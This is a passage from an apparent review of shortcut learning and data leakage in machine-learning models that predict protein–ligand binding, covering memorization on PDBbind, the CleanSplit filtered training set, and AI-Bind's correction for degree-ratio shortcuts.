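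*Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities* (2023) used explanations to examine what trained networks relied on. For a GCN, 69.9% of the edges that determined its predictions lay within the ligand, 23.2% between ligand and protein, and 6.9% within the protein. Across six kinds of GNN, the paper found strong signs that the networks memorized ligands and no signs that they memorized proteins, though some used ligand–protein contacts more when binding was strong. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each kind of edge is, and the usual doubts about explanations apply. They are evidence of what the networks used, but they don't show what caused the networks' errors.

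### Removing similar complexes from the training data

The benchmark makes memorization easy. According to *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions*, all the proteins and a third of the ligands in the test set also occur in the training set, though no protein-ligand pair occurs in both.

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) re-split the database to keep similar proteins and ligands from ending up in different subsets. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that R falls by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models under the new split. But re-splitting changes the test complexes as well as the training data, so the new test may simply be harder.

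Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, kept the test set fixed and changed the training data. They compared every training complex with every test complex by the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the ligand and its position in the binding site. Nearly half of the test complexes (49%) had a close match in the training set with a similar binding strength. The researchers removed 711 training complexes that matched test cases and another 1,451 that largely repeated other training complexes, and called the resulting training set CleanSplit.

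The table gives errors on CASF-2016 before and after this filtering. Pafnucy is a well-known older network, and GEMS is the researchers' own GNN.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS, ligand only | 1.424 | 1.572 |
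| GEMS, on 144 test complexes with no close match | 1.483 | 1.367 |

The last row is the best causal evidence in this literature. GEMS did better on these 144 complexes after filtering, when it should have done worse if less training data were the only reason its overall performance fell. Its error on the other 141 complexes, calculated from these figures, rose from roughly 0.88 to 1.24. The close matches had therefore been improving the benchmark score without improving predictions for unfamiliar complexes.

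The size of the effect is less certain, because the filter removes a similar complex only if its binding strength is within one pK unit of the test complex's. Suppose a test complex has a pK of 7 and three close matches in the training set, at 6.8, 7.1 and 9. The filter removes the first two and keeps the third, so a model that relies on similar training cases is left with only a misleading one. This may explain some of the rise in error on the 141 complexes and some of Pafnucy's rise in error.

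Pafnucy's error before filtering also looks unusually low. When Volkov trained it on older complexes and tested it on most of the same benchmark, its error was 1.429, close to the score after filtering. The error of GenScore, a more recent network, rose much less than Pafnucy's, to 1.362. GEMS may have had an advantage in this comparison, since the researchers redesigned it after an early version did badly after filtering.

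Graber and colleagues argue that models trained on CleanSplit have to learn how proteins and ligands interact, because GEMS does poorly without the protein. But GEMS's error with only the ligand is 1.572, less than 0.1 higher than Pafnucy's error with the whole complex. Including the protein did help GEMS more after filtering, reducing its error by 0.26 compared with 0.20 before. Even so, GEMS can still predict a good deal from the ligand alone, and some of that may reflect real chemistry.

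### Learning which molecules bind often

A related task is to predict whether a protein and a ligand bind at all. Known results form a network with proteins on one side, ligands on the other, and a link for each tested pair, marked as binding or not. In *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) found models taking the reverse shortcut, using the structure of this network instead of the chemical features.

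The cause is uneven testing. In the data used to train DeepPurpose, a published deep learning model, 3,084 of 10,416 ligands have only binding results and 6,539 have only non-binding ones. Chatterjee and colleagues describe each molecule by its degree ratio

$$\rho = \frac{k^+}{k^+ + k^-}$$

where k⁺ and k⁻ count its binding and non-binding results. A ligand with one binding and two non-binding results has a ratio of 0.33. For the 92% of ligands with a ratio of exactly 0 or 1, a model can get every training pair right by recognising the ligand and repeating its usual result.

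DeepPurpose receives a text description of the ligand and the protein's amino acid sequence, but not the network. It can still learn the ratios by using these inputs as identifiers for the molecules, as GNNs did with random noise on Amazon Photo. Chatterjee and colleagues compared DeepPurpose with a configuration model, which uses only the number of results of each kind for every molecule. Scores are AUC, which ranges from 0 to 1.

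| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Configuration model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Known proteins and ligands, new pair | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, known ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New protein and new ligand | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Two further results suggest that DeepPurpose did use the shortcut. In the trained model, predictions for a protein had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that protein's degree ratio. When the researchers shuffled the chemical descriptions among the molecules and retrained the model, AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, so the descriptions' chemical content was hardly needed for the ordinary test score.

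The low score on new molecules fits this account but doesn't prove it, because pairs of entirely new molecules would also be harder for a model without the shortcut. Showing that the shortcut caused the drop would require removing it from the training data and testing on the same pairs.

To correct for the shortcut, AI-Bind balances each molecule's binding and non-binding results by adding pairs presumed not to bind because the protein and ligand are seven steps apart in the network of known binding pairs. Its main model, VecNet, also uses descriptions pretrained on millions of other molecules. On new proteins and ligands, DeepPurpose scored 0.646 with the balanced data, up from 0.61, and VecNet scored 0.75.

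However, the test pairs changed along with the training data. The configuration model does no better than chance on new molecules, so its average precision equals the share of binding pairs in the test set. That share rose from 0.30 to 0.46 between the two tests, so the test sets differed considerably. The rise from 0.61 to 0.646 is also smaller than the first score's standard deviation of 0.074. VecNet's lead over DeepPurpose is better supported because both used the balanced data, but it reflects a different network and pretraining, not the removal of the shortcut.

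Chatterjee and colleagues also checked VecNet against docking, a physical simulation of binding, on proteins linked to COVID-19. Of the 84 top predictions they could simulate, 74 met the threshold for binding, −1.75 kilocalories per mole, where lower values mean stronger binding. The threshold was lenient, and at least half of the pairs VecNet ranked lowest also met it, since their median was −3.0. The top pairs had a much stronger median of −7.65, which is better evidence that the ranking carries over to proteins absent from the training data.
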